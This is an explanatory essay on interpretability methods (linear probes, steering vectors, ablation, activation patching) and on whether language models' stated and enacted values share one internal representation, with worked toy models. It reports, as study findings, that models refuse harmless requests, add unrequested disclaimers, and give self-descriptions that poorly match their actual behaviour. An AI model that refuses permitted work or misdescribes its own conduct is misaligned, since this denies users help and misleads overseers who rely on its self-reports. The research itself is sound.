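# What probes and steering can and cannot show about shared value representations in language models

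## What it means for stated and enacted values to share a representation

Large language models give fairly stable answers to self-report questionnaires, but those answers poorly predict how the models behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put 300 questionnaire items to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each. The items described habits on which models differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the same models' replies to everyday user requests. A panel of three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Across the five traits that emerged from the questionnaire, self-reports correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Agreement between the human and model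 raters was much higher, at 0.51.

| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
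| Verbosity | disclaimers, preambles, unasked offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Noise in the human ratings does not explain the result. Contreras estimated that, given the ratings' reliability, a perfect self-report would still have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people and judges agreed best on which models were cautious, yet the models' own descriptions correlated slightly negatively with those ratings. Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models its interval (−0.18 to 0.70) includes zero, and self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Contreras cautions that a rating scale and an open-ended chat are different formats, which may account for part of the gap.

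These traits are habits of style. Research on values themselves often takes its list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has ten. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) lists them as achievement, power, self-direction, hedonism, stimulation, benevolence, universalism, conformity, security and tradition. They form a circle in which compatible values sit side by side and conflicting ones lie opposite. Schwartz (2022) gives power and universalism as one example of a conflict.

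In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), language models and people filled in a questionnaire on these ten values and then made choices in scenarios about work, study, relationships and everyday ethics. Questionnaire scores correlated with choices at 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people, so stated and enacted values match only loosely in people too.

A *stated value* is what a model says it values or would do. An *enacted value* is the value its choices favour in a concrete decision. For example, one prompt in *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) draws on the self-report channel by asking whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. Others draw on the behaviour channel by having the model pick "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer.

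Correlations like these don't show what inside the model produces the outputs. One internal variable may influence both the answer about stereotypes and the choice of pronoun, while something else makes the two outputs differ. Or the model may compute its self-descriptions and its decisions separately, with no shared variable. Even a strong correlation would not show that they share one, because two separate mechanisms learned from the same training data could easily agree most of the time.

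Whether stated and enacted values share a representation matters to anyone who wants to check a model by asking it questions, or to change its conduct by changing how it describes itself. If what the model says about its values and how it acts both depend on one variable, changing that variable should change both. If they only tend to agree, they could diverge in situations unlike those tested.

### Activations and what researchers do with them

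Looking for such a variable means looking at the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. A language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer and every token position it computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and this vector is an *activation*. Most of the methods below work on the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

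$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output is added, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a block that transforms each position separately. Because every step is an addition, anything a layer or a researcher adds to the stream remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

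Researchers who study values this way begin with a concept of their own, such as Power, and look for something in the network that matches it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept-based interpretability and contrasts it with reverse engineering, in which researchers first take the network apart and then work out what each part does. Starting from the concept is quicker, but the network may not contain a part that corresponds to it.

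The usual candidate for such a part is a *direction*, meaning a vector $v$ in the space of activations. If $v$ has length 1, the projection of an activation onto it is a single number, which serves as a score for how much of the concept is present:

$$s = v \cdot h$$

For an activation with two coordinates, $h = (3, 1)$, and the direction $v = (1, 0)$, the score is 3. Using a direction this way assumes that a concept lies along a straight line in activation space. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

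Directions come from data, and there are two common ways of getting them. A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. One might record the activation at the last token before a model answers each questionnaire item, label each recording with the rating the model went on to give, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

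comes as close as possible to the label. For a numerical rating $g$ does nothing; for a category it turns the result into probabilities. The weight vector $w$ is itself a direction. A *difference-in-means vector* needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations over examples that show the property, averages them again over examples that do not, and subtracts:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{property present}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{property absent})$$

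For Power, the examples might be answers that value being in charge and answers that dismiss it as unimportant, or they might be decisions to take control and decisions to decline it. The formula can yield different vectors for these two sets of examples.

Probes leave the model as it was. The remaining methods interfere with it while it runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation and lets the later layers carry on from the altered vector:

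$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its direction. With $\alpha = 2$, the vector $(3, 1)$ above becomes $(5, 1)$.

*Removal*, also known as ablation, subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. For a $v$ of length 1,

$$\tilde{h} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

which turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$. The score along $v$ is now zero for every prompt, so the later layers can no longer read anything from it. The same subtraction works on other vectors too: a researcher can strip one direction out of a steering vector before using it, and see how much of the steering effect survives.

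*Activation patching* takes its replacement from the model itself. The researcher runs the model on prompt $x$, stores the activation at some layer and token position, then runs it on a different prompt $x'$ and swaps the stored activation in:

$$h(x') \leftarrow h(x)$$

After the swap, the rest of the model runs normally. The effect of the patch is the change in some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular answer, compared with an untouched run on $x'$. A researcher can also swap only the part of the activation along one direction. A steering vector may push an activation to a value the model would never produce on its own, whereas a patch inserts something the model computed in another context.

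### Four claims of increasing strength

"The model represents the value of Power" can mean several things, and the methods above bear on different ones. Suppose a questionnaire asks a model how much it matters to be in charge, and a task has it choose between a plan that gives one partner control of a budget and a plan that splits control among all of them. Four claims about these two prompts are worth keeping apart:

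1. *Decodable.* A probe can predict the rating, or the choice, from the activations.
2. *Steerable.* Adding a direction to the activations changes the rating or the choice.
3. *In use.* In ordinary runs, with nobody intervening, the output depends on where the activation lies along that direction.
4. *Shared.* The rating and the choice depend on the same variable, and both prompts give that variable its value.

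The first claim can be true without the second. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a betting experiment with Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Across prompts, the projection onto a direction in layer 18 rose with the size of the model's wagers. But adding the direction barely changed the model's risk-taking, and adding it with the opposite sign did not produce the opposite effect. The direction carried some information about the wagers but did not give the experimenters a reliable way to change them.

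Even if steering with a representation changes a model's behavior, the model may not use that representation when no one intervenes. Steering puts the model in a state that the researcher created. If its choice about the budget then changes, some later computation responds to the added vector, but the model may ordinarily make that choice in another way. To show that the model ordinarily uses the representation, researchers need to know how the model's output depends on the variation in the representation that prompts produce.

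A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and *sufficient* if activating it alone reproduces the behaviour. Components in real networks are seldom fully both. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers have identified as responsible for a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behaviour. Removal can also wrongly suggest that a model does not use a direction. If the behaviour survives, the model may never have depended on the direction, or it may also hold the same information elsewhere. Use is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a model uses a representation should include an estimate of how much.

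The fourth claim differs from the others because it compares two contexts. A research team could show that the model uses one direction when it fills in the questionnaire and another when it decides about the budget, name both "Power", and still not know whether the two contexts share a representation. A *shared representation* here is an internal variable whose value is set in both contexts and on which both outputs depend. Both conditions are necessary. If the questionnaire changes the variable but the budget task leaves it at a default value, the variable cannot explain differences between budget decisions, even though the decision pathway would respond if someone changed the variable by hand.

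However, stated and enacted values can share a representation without agreeing. A choice about a budget may depend partly on a general variable for Power but mostly on the figures in the prompt. Questionnaire scores would then predict choices badly even though the variable is shared. So the low correlations in the behavioural studies do not rule out a shared representation, nor would high correlations prove that one exists.

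### Three accounts of the gap

Three explanations for why a model's statements and actions differ are all consistent with what the model says and does. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for the case of risk.

Under the *separate representations* account, the model computes its self-description from one internal variable and its decision from another. The two variables may well carry similar information, since both come from the same training, but changing one need not change the other. "Power" would then be a single label that researchers had applied to two different variables.

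On the *different readout* account, one variable feeds both ratings and choices, but through different pathways. The rating pathway might add a bias towards the answer people approve of, while the choice pathway might transmit the variable only weakly or let the details of the task outweigh it. The model's ratings and choices would then correlate poorly even though they share a representation.

The third account is that the gap is an *elicitation artefact*, meaning the questionnaire and the task never put the model in comparable states. In one comparison from Gu and colleagues, the general question asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the matching scenarios has a car that can spare five pedestrians by striking two other people. A model could answer yes to the general question and decline to swerve without contradicting itself, because swerving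 would kill two people instead of one. When prompts differ like this, a gap in the outputs reflects the prompts, and whether stated and enacted values share a representation remains open until the prompts are better matched.

Both accounts can also be true, each explaining part of the gap, and plausible stories about training are consistent with either. Contreras suggests that post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, shapes how a model describes itself without constraining the description to match its conduct. The mismatch could arise from a separate variable for self-description or, just as easily, from a pathway that uses a shared variable but shifts the answer towards what a careful, helpful assistant would say. Comparing only prompts and replies would give the same result in either case.

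### A model with two coordinates

A deliberately tiny example makes it possible to work out what each method would find when the right answer is known. Let the activation have two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. Across ordinary prompts each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The model produces two numbers from them. The statement score says how strongly its self-description favours some value, such as Power, and the choice score says how strongly its decision does. There are two versions of the model:

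| Version | Statement score | Choice score |
|---|---|---|
| SHARED | $2 \cdot h_1$ | $2 \cdot h_1$ |
| SEPARATE | $2 \cdot h_1$ | $2 \cdot h_2$ |

For a prompt that produces $h = (1, 0.8)$, SHARED gives a statement score of 2 and a choice score of 2, while SEPARATE gives 2 and 1.6. The activations follow the same pattern in both versions, which differ only in the coordinate that the choice depends on. The example omits different readout and elicitation artefacts to keep the arithmetic short and isolate the contrast between one variable and two. The question for each method is whether it can distinguish SHARED from SEPARATE.

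## What a probe shows when it predicts values or choices

A probe that predicts a model's ratings or choices from its activations supports the weakest of the four claims, that the value is decodable. Even for that claim, how strong the evidence is depends on how the researcher trained the probe.

### From labels to a held-out score

A researcher training a probe must first choose labels, which determine what the probe learns to predict. For the earlier pair of prompts, the questionnaire item about being in charge and the decision about a shared budget, the labels could be the model's own ratings, the plan it chose in each budget task, or an outside judgment of how relevant each text is to power. A speech denouncing the lust for power is about power but doesn't endorse it, so a probe trained on relevance should score it highly and one trained on endorsement should not.

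The next step is to choose which token and layer to record from. Many researchers use the last token before the answer, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. But the activation there also carries information about the word or digit the model is about to produce. A probe that predicts a rating of 5 may only be detecting that the next token is "5", which it could do just as well if the question were about spicy food instead of values. Recording at an earlier token avoids some of this problem. Researchers usually train one probe at each layer and keep the best.

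Then comes the fit. A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activation, which makes 3,584 weights for a model such as Gemma 2 9B. A questionnaire might supply 300 examples. With so many more weights than examples, a linear probe can almost always reproduce its training labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them by coin toss. Researchers therefore often penalise large weights. Ridge regression, for example, chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

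$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One side effect is that the probe spreads its weight over coordinates that vary together, even if only one of them matters.

Since training accuracy means so little, a probe should be judged by its accuracy on examples it has not seen. When a model answers every questionnaire item many times, as in Contreras's study, a probe could score well by recognising the item if its repeats are split between the training and test data. Holding out whole items prevents this, and holding out whole topics is a stricter test. Choosing the layer also requires separate data, because picking the best of 36 layers by test accuracy slightly overstates how well that layer performs.

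A good score on a careful test shows that the activations contain information about the label in a form that a simple formula can extract. It doesn't show that the later layers extract it, because the probe is a separately trained model and nothing in the network depends on its output. The presence of the information is also a weak finding by itself. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so a flexible enough classifier could in principle predict from the text anything a probe can predict from the activations. A successful linear probe also shows that the network has made the information easy to extract.

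### Properties a model encodes without needing them

Researchers worked out what probes show by studying grammar, well before anyone probed for values. Barez and colleagues say probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations. High accuracy made it easy to conclude that the network relied on the property.

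Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that conclusion by training networks on data in which a property never varied and so couldn't help with the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks only on about 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample in which tense varied. They then froze the networks and trained probes to identify the tense of new sentences, keeping the words that carry tense in the test set out of the probe's training set. They repeated the procedure for grammatical number. These are the probe accuracies, in percent, for a recurrent network that averages its internal states over the sentence; guessing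 would give 50.

| Property probed | Property varied in training | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped with the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the tense probe's accuracy on this network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, which is still above chance. With random vectors, accuracy was also similar whether tense had varied in training (63.8 percent) or not (63.1 percent).

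In an artificial version of the task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The experimenters inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors kept less information about it.

These were recurrent and bag-of-words networks, older and far smaller than current language models. The result probably matters more for the newer models, because their vectors are much larger and training on next-word prediction favors encoding almost any property of a text, whatever decision a researcher later asks for.

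A different worry is that the probe itself does the work. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label, so that "budget" might always belong to category 7 and "run" always to category 2, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the activations. The labels have no linguistic structure, so a probe can succeed on this *control task* only by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang then defined

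$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy, but one scores 90 percent on the control task and the other 70. Their selectivities are 7 and 27 points, so the second result is much better evidence about the activations. Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can change conclusions. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

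A control task for a value probe could assign a random label to each topic, such as budgets, hiring or holidays. Assigning random labels to individual questionnaire items would not work, because the labels of held-out items would be unpredictable. If the probe learns the topic labels as easily as it learns the model's choices, its success with the choices may come from recognising topics. But even a selective probe, one that predicts the choices much better than the control labels, could be relying on a feature that accompanies the value in every topic.

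### Probes that pick up a correlated feature

If texts endorsing power also tend to be assertive in tone, a probe for Power may rely partly on tone, even when the activations contain a clean Power feature that would give 100 percent accuracy on its own. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen with classifiers that maximise the margin, meaning the distance between the dividing line and the nearest example. Logistic regression, a common way to fit probes, approaches the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough.

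Four made-up examples are enough to see how it happens. Let the first coordinate be Power and the second be assertiveness. The texts that endorse power sit at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and the texts that dismiss it sit at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Now let the probe weight both coordinates equally, using the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. For the two endorsing texts the distances from the dividing line are

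$$\frac{1 + 1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.41 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.41$$

and the dismissing texts mirror them. The margin has grown from 1 to 1.41, so training prefers the probe that gives tone as much weight as Power. It classifies every training example correctly, but a mild endorsement in a timid voice, at $(1, -1.5)$, lands on the wrong side.

The experiments show the same effect without relying on the proof's assumptions. In one, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples without negation words, so that negation was of no help in the task. They then probed the network for negation, varying the share $\kappa$ of examples on which the two labels agreed (both contradiction and negation, or neither). At $\kappa = 0.5$, where the labels are unrelated, the probe was right about 50 percent of the time, as expected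 if the information is missing. Its accuracy rose with $\kappa$. A probe that detected contradiction perfectly but had no information about negation would score exactly $\kappa$, or 80 percent at $\kappa = 0.8$. In another experiment, where the representation did contain the probed concept, accuracy was about 94.5 percent with unrelated labels and again rose with the correlation, which made the evidence for the concept look stronger than it was.

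They also propose a check. Collect the examples on which the correlation breaks, such as timid endorsements of power and assertive dismissals of it, and compare the probe's accuracy there with that of a clean probe, trained on data in which tone never varies:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of the clean probe}} \right|$$

If the figure is 60 percent for the probe and 90 percent for the clean one, the score is 0.33. This is difficult for values because a researcher has to think of the correlated feature before testing for it.

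An experiment on images gives some idea of how accurate a probe can be using only correlated features. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, to detect 148 everyday concepts such as cars, dogs and buildings. They trained each probe on 50 images that contained its concept and 50 that did not. All the probes separated their training images perfectly, and they averaged 81 percent accuracy on new images. The researchers then collected images that a probe had wrongly flagged, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe classified as containing one, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without the concept. Although the second probes were trained without any examples of their concepts, they still averaged 74 percent on the original test, where guessing would score 50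 percent.

Visualisations suggested that the standard probe for cars had learned to respond to roads and vegetation. Some of the 74 percent may have a less troubling explanation, since a donkey mistaken for a horse does share features with horses. Even so, a probe can keep most of its above-chance accuracy when its training set contains no instance of the concept. Value probes seem at least as vulnerable to this problem, because it is harder to say what counts as an instance of Power than of a car.

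### Value probes that carry over from definitions to stories

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values on one kind of text and tested them on another. The values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. The researchers used six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

For each value, GPT-4o was asked to write 400 sentences containing the value's name and 400 unrelated to it. One patriotism sentence describes how patriotism unites diverse populations, and one unrelated sentence describes wildflowers and children playing in a park. A language model then wrote a short interpretation of every sentence, and GPT-4o scored each word of the interpretations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it related to the value. The probes learned to predict these scores from the output of one layer's MLP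 block, usually around the middle of the network. Zhang and colleagues applied the probes in three conditions and also used the probes' weight vectors for steering.

| Condition | Text the probe scored | Question for the steered model | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | interpretations kept out of training | Is this text related to the value? | no clear change |
| Event | stories, plus passages from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN | Is this text related to the value? | more "yes" answers |
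| Decision | the model's analysis of the values in a story | What would you do, A or B? | more choices of the option that reflects the value |

To test whether each probe was specific to its value, all ten probes were run on the texts for all ten values, and the scores were averaged over tokens. Matched pairs, such as the courage probe on courage texts, scored higher than mismatched pairs in every condition and in all six models. Three commercial models also rated the event texts for each value, and their ratings agreed well with the probe scores. The result in the abstract condition is slightly inflated because the same held-out texts were used to choose the best layer, but that can't explain the results in the other two conditions.

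Matching across ten values rules out some trivial explanations. For example, if the probes responded only to an earnest, essay-like style, every probe would score high on every value's texts. Transfer from definitions to stories rules out more, because the two kinds of text differ in length, form and subject. A defender of the strong reading could fairly argue that a surface cue would have to persist through all these changes and still distinguish the right value, and that the concept itself is most likely to persist.

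I would grant much of this if the question were whether the models represent patriotism as a topic. But stories about patriotism and definitions of it both tend to mention nations and soldiers, so a probe could match them by vocabulary. Some of the test stories even name the value, such as a courage story about a scientist sustained "not by courage" but by ego. A useful baseline would be a probe trained on word counts or on the output of a separate text encoder. One study of preference probes, described later, makes this comparison. If the baseline probe transfers equally well, the texts explain the transfer without any special fact about the model.

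Despite its name, the decision condition also didn't require the model to choose anything. The prompt for the probed text had the model analyse a story from the perspective of human values. Such an analysis will often name the values it discusses, which makes it similar to the text the probe was trained on.

The probe's labels came from GPT-4o, which scored words for their relation to a value, so a text that attacks patriotism could score as high as one that praises it. Nothing in the probe's training depended on what the model itself values, either in its ratings or in its choices. Transfer here means that a direction for the topic of patriotism, learned from definitions, also tracks that topic in stories and commentary. This is a finding about how these models organise concepts, and a shared representation of stated and enacted patriotism might well build on such a direction. But the experiment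 did not measure the model's stated values, and its probing half did not measure enacted values either.

The steering experiments did involve choices. In one scenario, a tired character has promised to go hiking with a friend. Without steering, Llama 3 8B kept the commitment. With the rest direction added, it chose to explain and reschedule. So a direction learned from abstract text can change a concrete choice, which probe accuracy alone could not have shown. This doesn't establish whether the unsteered model relies on that direction when it chooses.

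Zhang and colleagues found no effect in the abstract condition and take this as a sign that abstract values act as stable anchors. They also mention a simpler possibility, that those texts were so clearly relevant or irrelevant that no push of this size could change the model's answer. The simpler explanation seems better to me. For events and decisions, they kept only texts on which the model's answer could go either way, but its answers on the abstract texts remained polarised. Since the conditions differ in this way, comparing them can't show that abstract values are harder to move.

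### What the toy model adds

In both versions of the two-coordinate model, a probe fitted to statement scores by ordinary regression recovers the weights $(2, 0)$ exactly. If we use the same probe to predict choices without retraining it, the correlation between prediction and choice is 1 in SHARED, where choices also depend on $h_1$. In SEPARATE, where choices depend on $h_2$, it is 0.9, the same as the correlation between the two coordinates.

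Here the probe predicts choices very well from $h_1$, even though changing $h_1$ by hand in SEPARATE would not change any choice. The probe transfers only because ordinary prompts move $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. If each choice were a yes-or-no decision determined by the sign of $h_2$, and the coordinates followed a normal distribution, the statement probe would predict about 86 percent of the choices correctly.

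With perfect data, a researcher could still distinguish a correlation of 1 from one of 0.9. But real choices are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. If 81 percent of the variance in measured choices reflects the choice score and the rest is random, the highest possible correlation is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. SHARED with that much noise gives the same correlation as SEPARATE with none, so a researcher can't infer the number of variables from a transfer correlation of 0.9 or 0.6. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would only measure the same correlation more precisely. It would help to find prompts on which $h_1$ and $h_2$ diverge, or to intervene on one of the two variables.

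### Comparing the directions of two probes

Instead of testing one probe in two contexts, a researcher can train two probes, one on statements and one on choices, and compare their weight vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. At first sight this solves the toy problem. Ordinary regression gives $(2, 0)$ for statements in both versions. For choices it gives $(2, 0)$ in SHARED and $(0, 2)$ in SEPARATE, so the cosines are 1 and 0.

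The solution is fragile because methods for finding a direction treat correlated coordinates differently. A difference-in-means vector includes everything that changes along with the label. When $h_1$ is high, $h_2$ is on average nine-tenths as high, so the statement vector points along $(1, 0.9)$. In SEPARATE, the choice vector points along $(0.9, 1)$, which is nearly the same direction. Ridge regression falls in between.

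| How the researcher finds the directions | Cosine in SHARED | Cosine in SEPARATE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.57 |
| Difference in means | 1 | 0.99 |

For the same model and the same two variables, the cosine is 0, 0.57 or 0.99 depending on the method. A high cosine between difference-in-means vectors is therefore poor evidence that the model has a single variable if the two properties are correlated in the data. Probes can also give similar scores when the cosine between them is 0, as the two regression probes in SEPARATE do. Their scores correlate at 0.9 across prompts.

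Published cosines tend to be moderate, and what a moderate value means depends on the comparison. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 3,584 dimensions that is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3584}} \approx 0.017$$

A cosine of 0.3 is then about 18 standard deviations above chance, so the two directions may be related, but the relation is small. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. Here that share is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and the other 91 percent is perpendicular. Removing the statement direction from the choice direction therefore leaves a vector with 95 percent of the original length. Only an intervention such as removal can test whether the 9 percent accounts for most of the choice direction's effect on the model's choices.

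Even "far above chance" is too strong, because the calculation assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and vectors computed from them, especially difference-in-means vectors, lean towards the directions of high variation. If nearly all the variation were spread equally over 50 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between unrelated vectors would be about $1/\sqrt{50} = 0.14$, and a similarity of 0.3 would be only about two standard deviations from zero.

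A better baseline for the similarity between two probes is the similarity between probes for different concepts in the same model. In the ResNet50 study, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44. Sinks and toilets often appear in the same rooms, so this cosine does not show that the network has one representation for both. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use it to interpret the average cosine of 0.62 between their standard probes and the probes trained without the concept. Part of the 0.62 follows from the design, since the standard probes were used to select the images on which the other probes were trained.

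For value probes, the matching comparison would be between probes whose directions nobody expects to be the same, such as Power in statements and Security in choices, trained on prompts of the same format. If those pairs also reach a cosine of 0.3, then 0.3 between the statement and choice probes for Power is little evidence of a shared representation. An upper reference point is just as useful, and it can come from two probes for the same value in the same context, each trained on half the data. Their cosine will not reach 1, because each probe fits some noise. If it is only 0.4, then 0.3 between a statement probe and a choice probe is close to the highest value one could expect.

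## What steering shows about the direction that was added

Steering, unlike probing, gives evidence about causes. Suppose a model splits control of a budget between partners in an ordinary run, but gives one partner full control when a researcher adds a Power vector. Adding the vector was sufficient to change the choice on that prompt and at that strength.

The two-coordinate model shows how much remains open. Its difference-in-means vector is proportional to $(1, 0.9)$. Adding $\alpha$ times this vector raises $h_1$ by $\alpha$ and $h_2$ by $0.9\alpha$, so the choice score moves by

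$$2 \cdot \alpha = 2\alpha \ \text{ in SHARED} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \cdot 0.9\alpha = 1.8\alpha \ \text{ in SEPARATE}$$

The statement score rises by $2\alpha$ in both SHARED and SEPARATE. For the prompt with $h = (1, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the choice score rises by 2 in SHARED, from 2 to 4, and by 1.8 in SEPARATE, from 1.6 to 3.4. The vector moves choices in SEPARATE because it contains some of each variable. A researcher who knows nothing else about the model can't use the difference between these increases to tell SHARED from SEPARATE, since a version of SHARED with a choice score of $1.8 \cdot h_1$ would respond to the vector just as SEPARATE does.

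Steering can also work through a part of the model that ordinary prompts never activate. For example, SEPARATE could have a third coordinate, $h_3$, that is 0 on every ordinary prompt, and a choice score of $2h_2 + 2h_3$. Adding $\alpha$ along $h_3$ would then raise the choice score by $2\alpha$, more than the difference-in-means vector does, even though $h_3$ explains none of the differences between the model's ordinary choices. Steering measures only how the model responds when its activations are moved along a direction, not how far ordinary prompts move them along it.

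Successful steering also does not mean that a probe would have found anything. *Steerable but Not Decodable* concerns function vectors, which encode a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Some steered the model with over 90 percent accuracy even though translating them directly into next-token probabilities gave incoherent words. A small nonlinear probe recovered the missing information in 5 of 10 such cases, but no decoder succeeded in the other 5.

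A failure to steer is hard to interpret too. The betting direction in *Representation Without Control* may have failed to change Gemma's wagers only because the experimenters added it at the last token of layer 18. They suggest trying layers 14 to 22 and all token positions before concluding that the direction gives no control.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Researchers often treat a successful steering vector as the model's own direction for a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one vector. Let $o(h)$ be the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token, as a function of the activation at the steered layer. For a small push,

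$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of $h$. Now take a vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, which is inert because it changes no logit. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, as far as the approximation holds. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$. If $h$ has $d$ coordinates and $J$ has rank $r$, the inert vectors fill a space of $d - r$ dimensions, called the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath also give a second proof, which rewrites the model in new coordinates, but they acknowledge that this requires changing the weights and so has no bearing on a fixed model.

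The size of the null space is uncertain. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and activations of about 4,000 coordinates, $J$ has far more rows than columns, so its shape does not force any vector to be inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath put $r$ at 57 of 4,096 dimensions for Llama 3.1 8B and 139 of 2,048 for Qwen2.5 3B, but they took these figures from how activations vary across prompts, not from $J$. Steering along a direction can have a strong effect even if activations hardly vary along it, as with $h_3$.

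A narrower version of the argument works without $r$. Researchers usually measure one number per prompt, such as how strongly the model prefers one budget plan to the other. For small pushes, that number changes only along one direction, so the other 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions have no effect on it. The results from a hundred test prompts therefore depend on at most a hundred dimensions, and many different vectors would have given the same results.

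However, $v + v_0$ still contains $v$. All the equivalent vectors have the same effective component and differ only in their inert parts, as is easy to see in the toy model.

| Vector added, times $\alpha$ | Cosine with $(1, 0.9)$ | Choice shift in SHARED | Choice shift in SEPARATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.9)$ | 1 | $2\alpha$ | $1.8\alpha$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.74 | $2\alpha$ | 0 |
| $(1, -5)$ | −0.51 | $2\alpha$ | $-10\alpha$ |

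In SHARED the second coordinate is inert and only the first has an effect. All three vectors have a first coordinate of 1, so they have the same effect, even the one with a negative cosine. Non-identifiability is therefore a serious problem for comparing whole vectors by cosine, but a much smaller one for the claim that something in $v$ affects the choice. In SEPARATE the second coordinate isn't inert, and the three vectors have different effects. A researcher who knew which components were inert for which output could tell the two versions apart.

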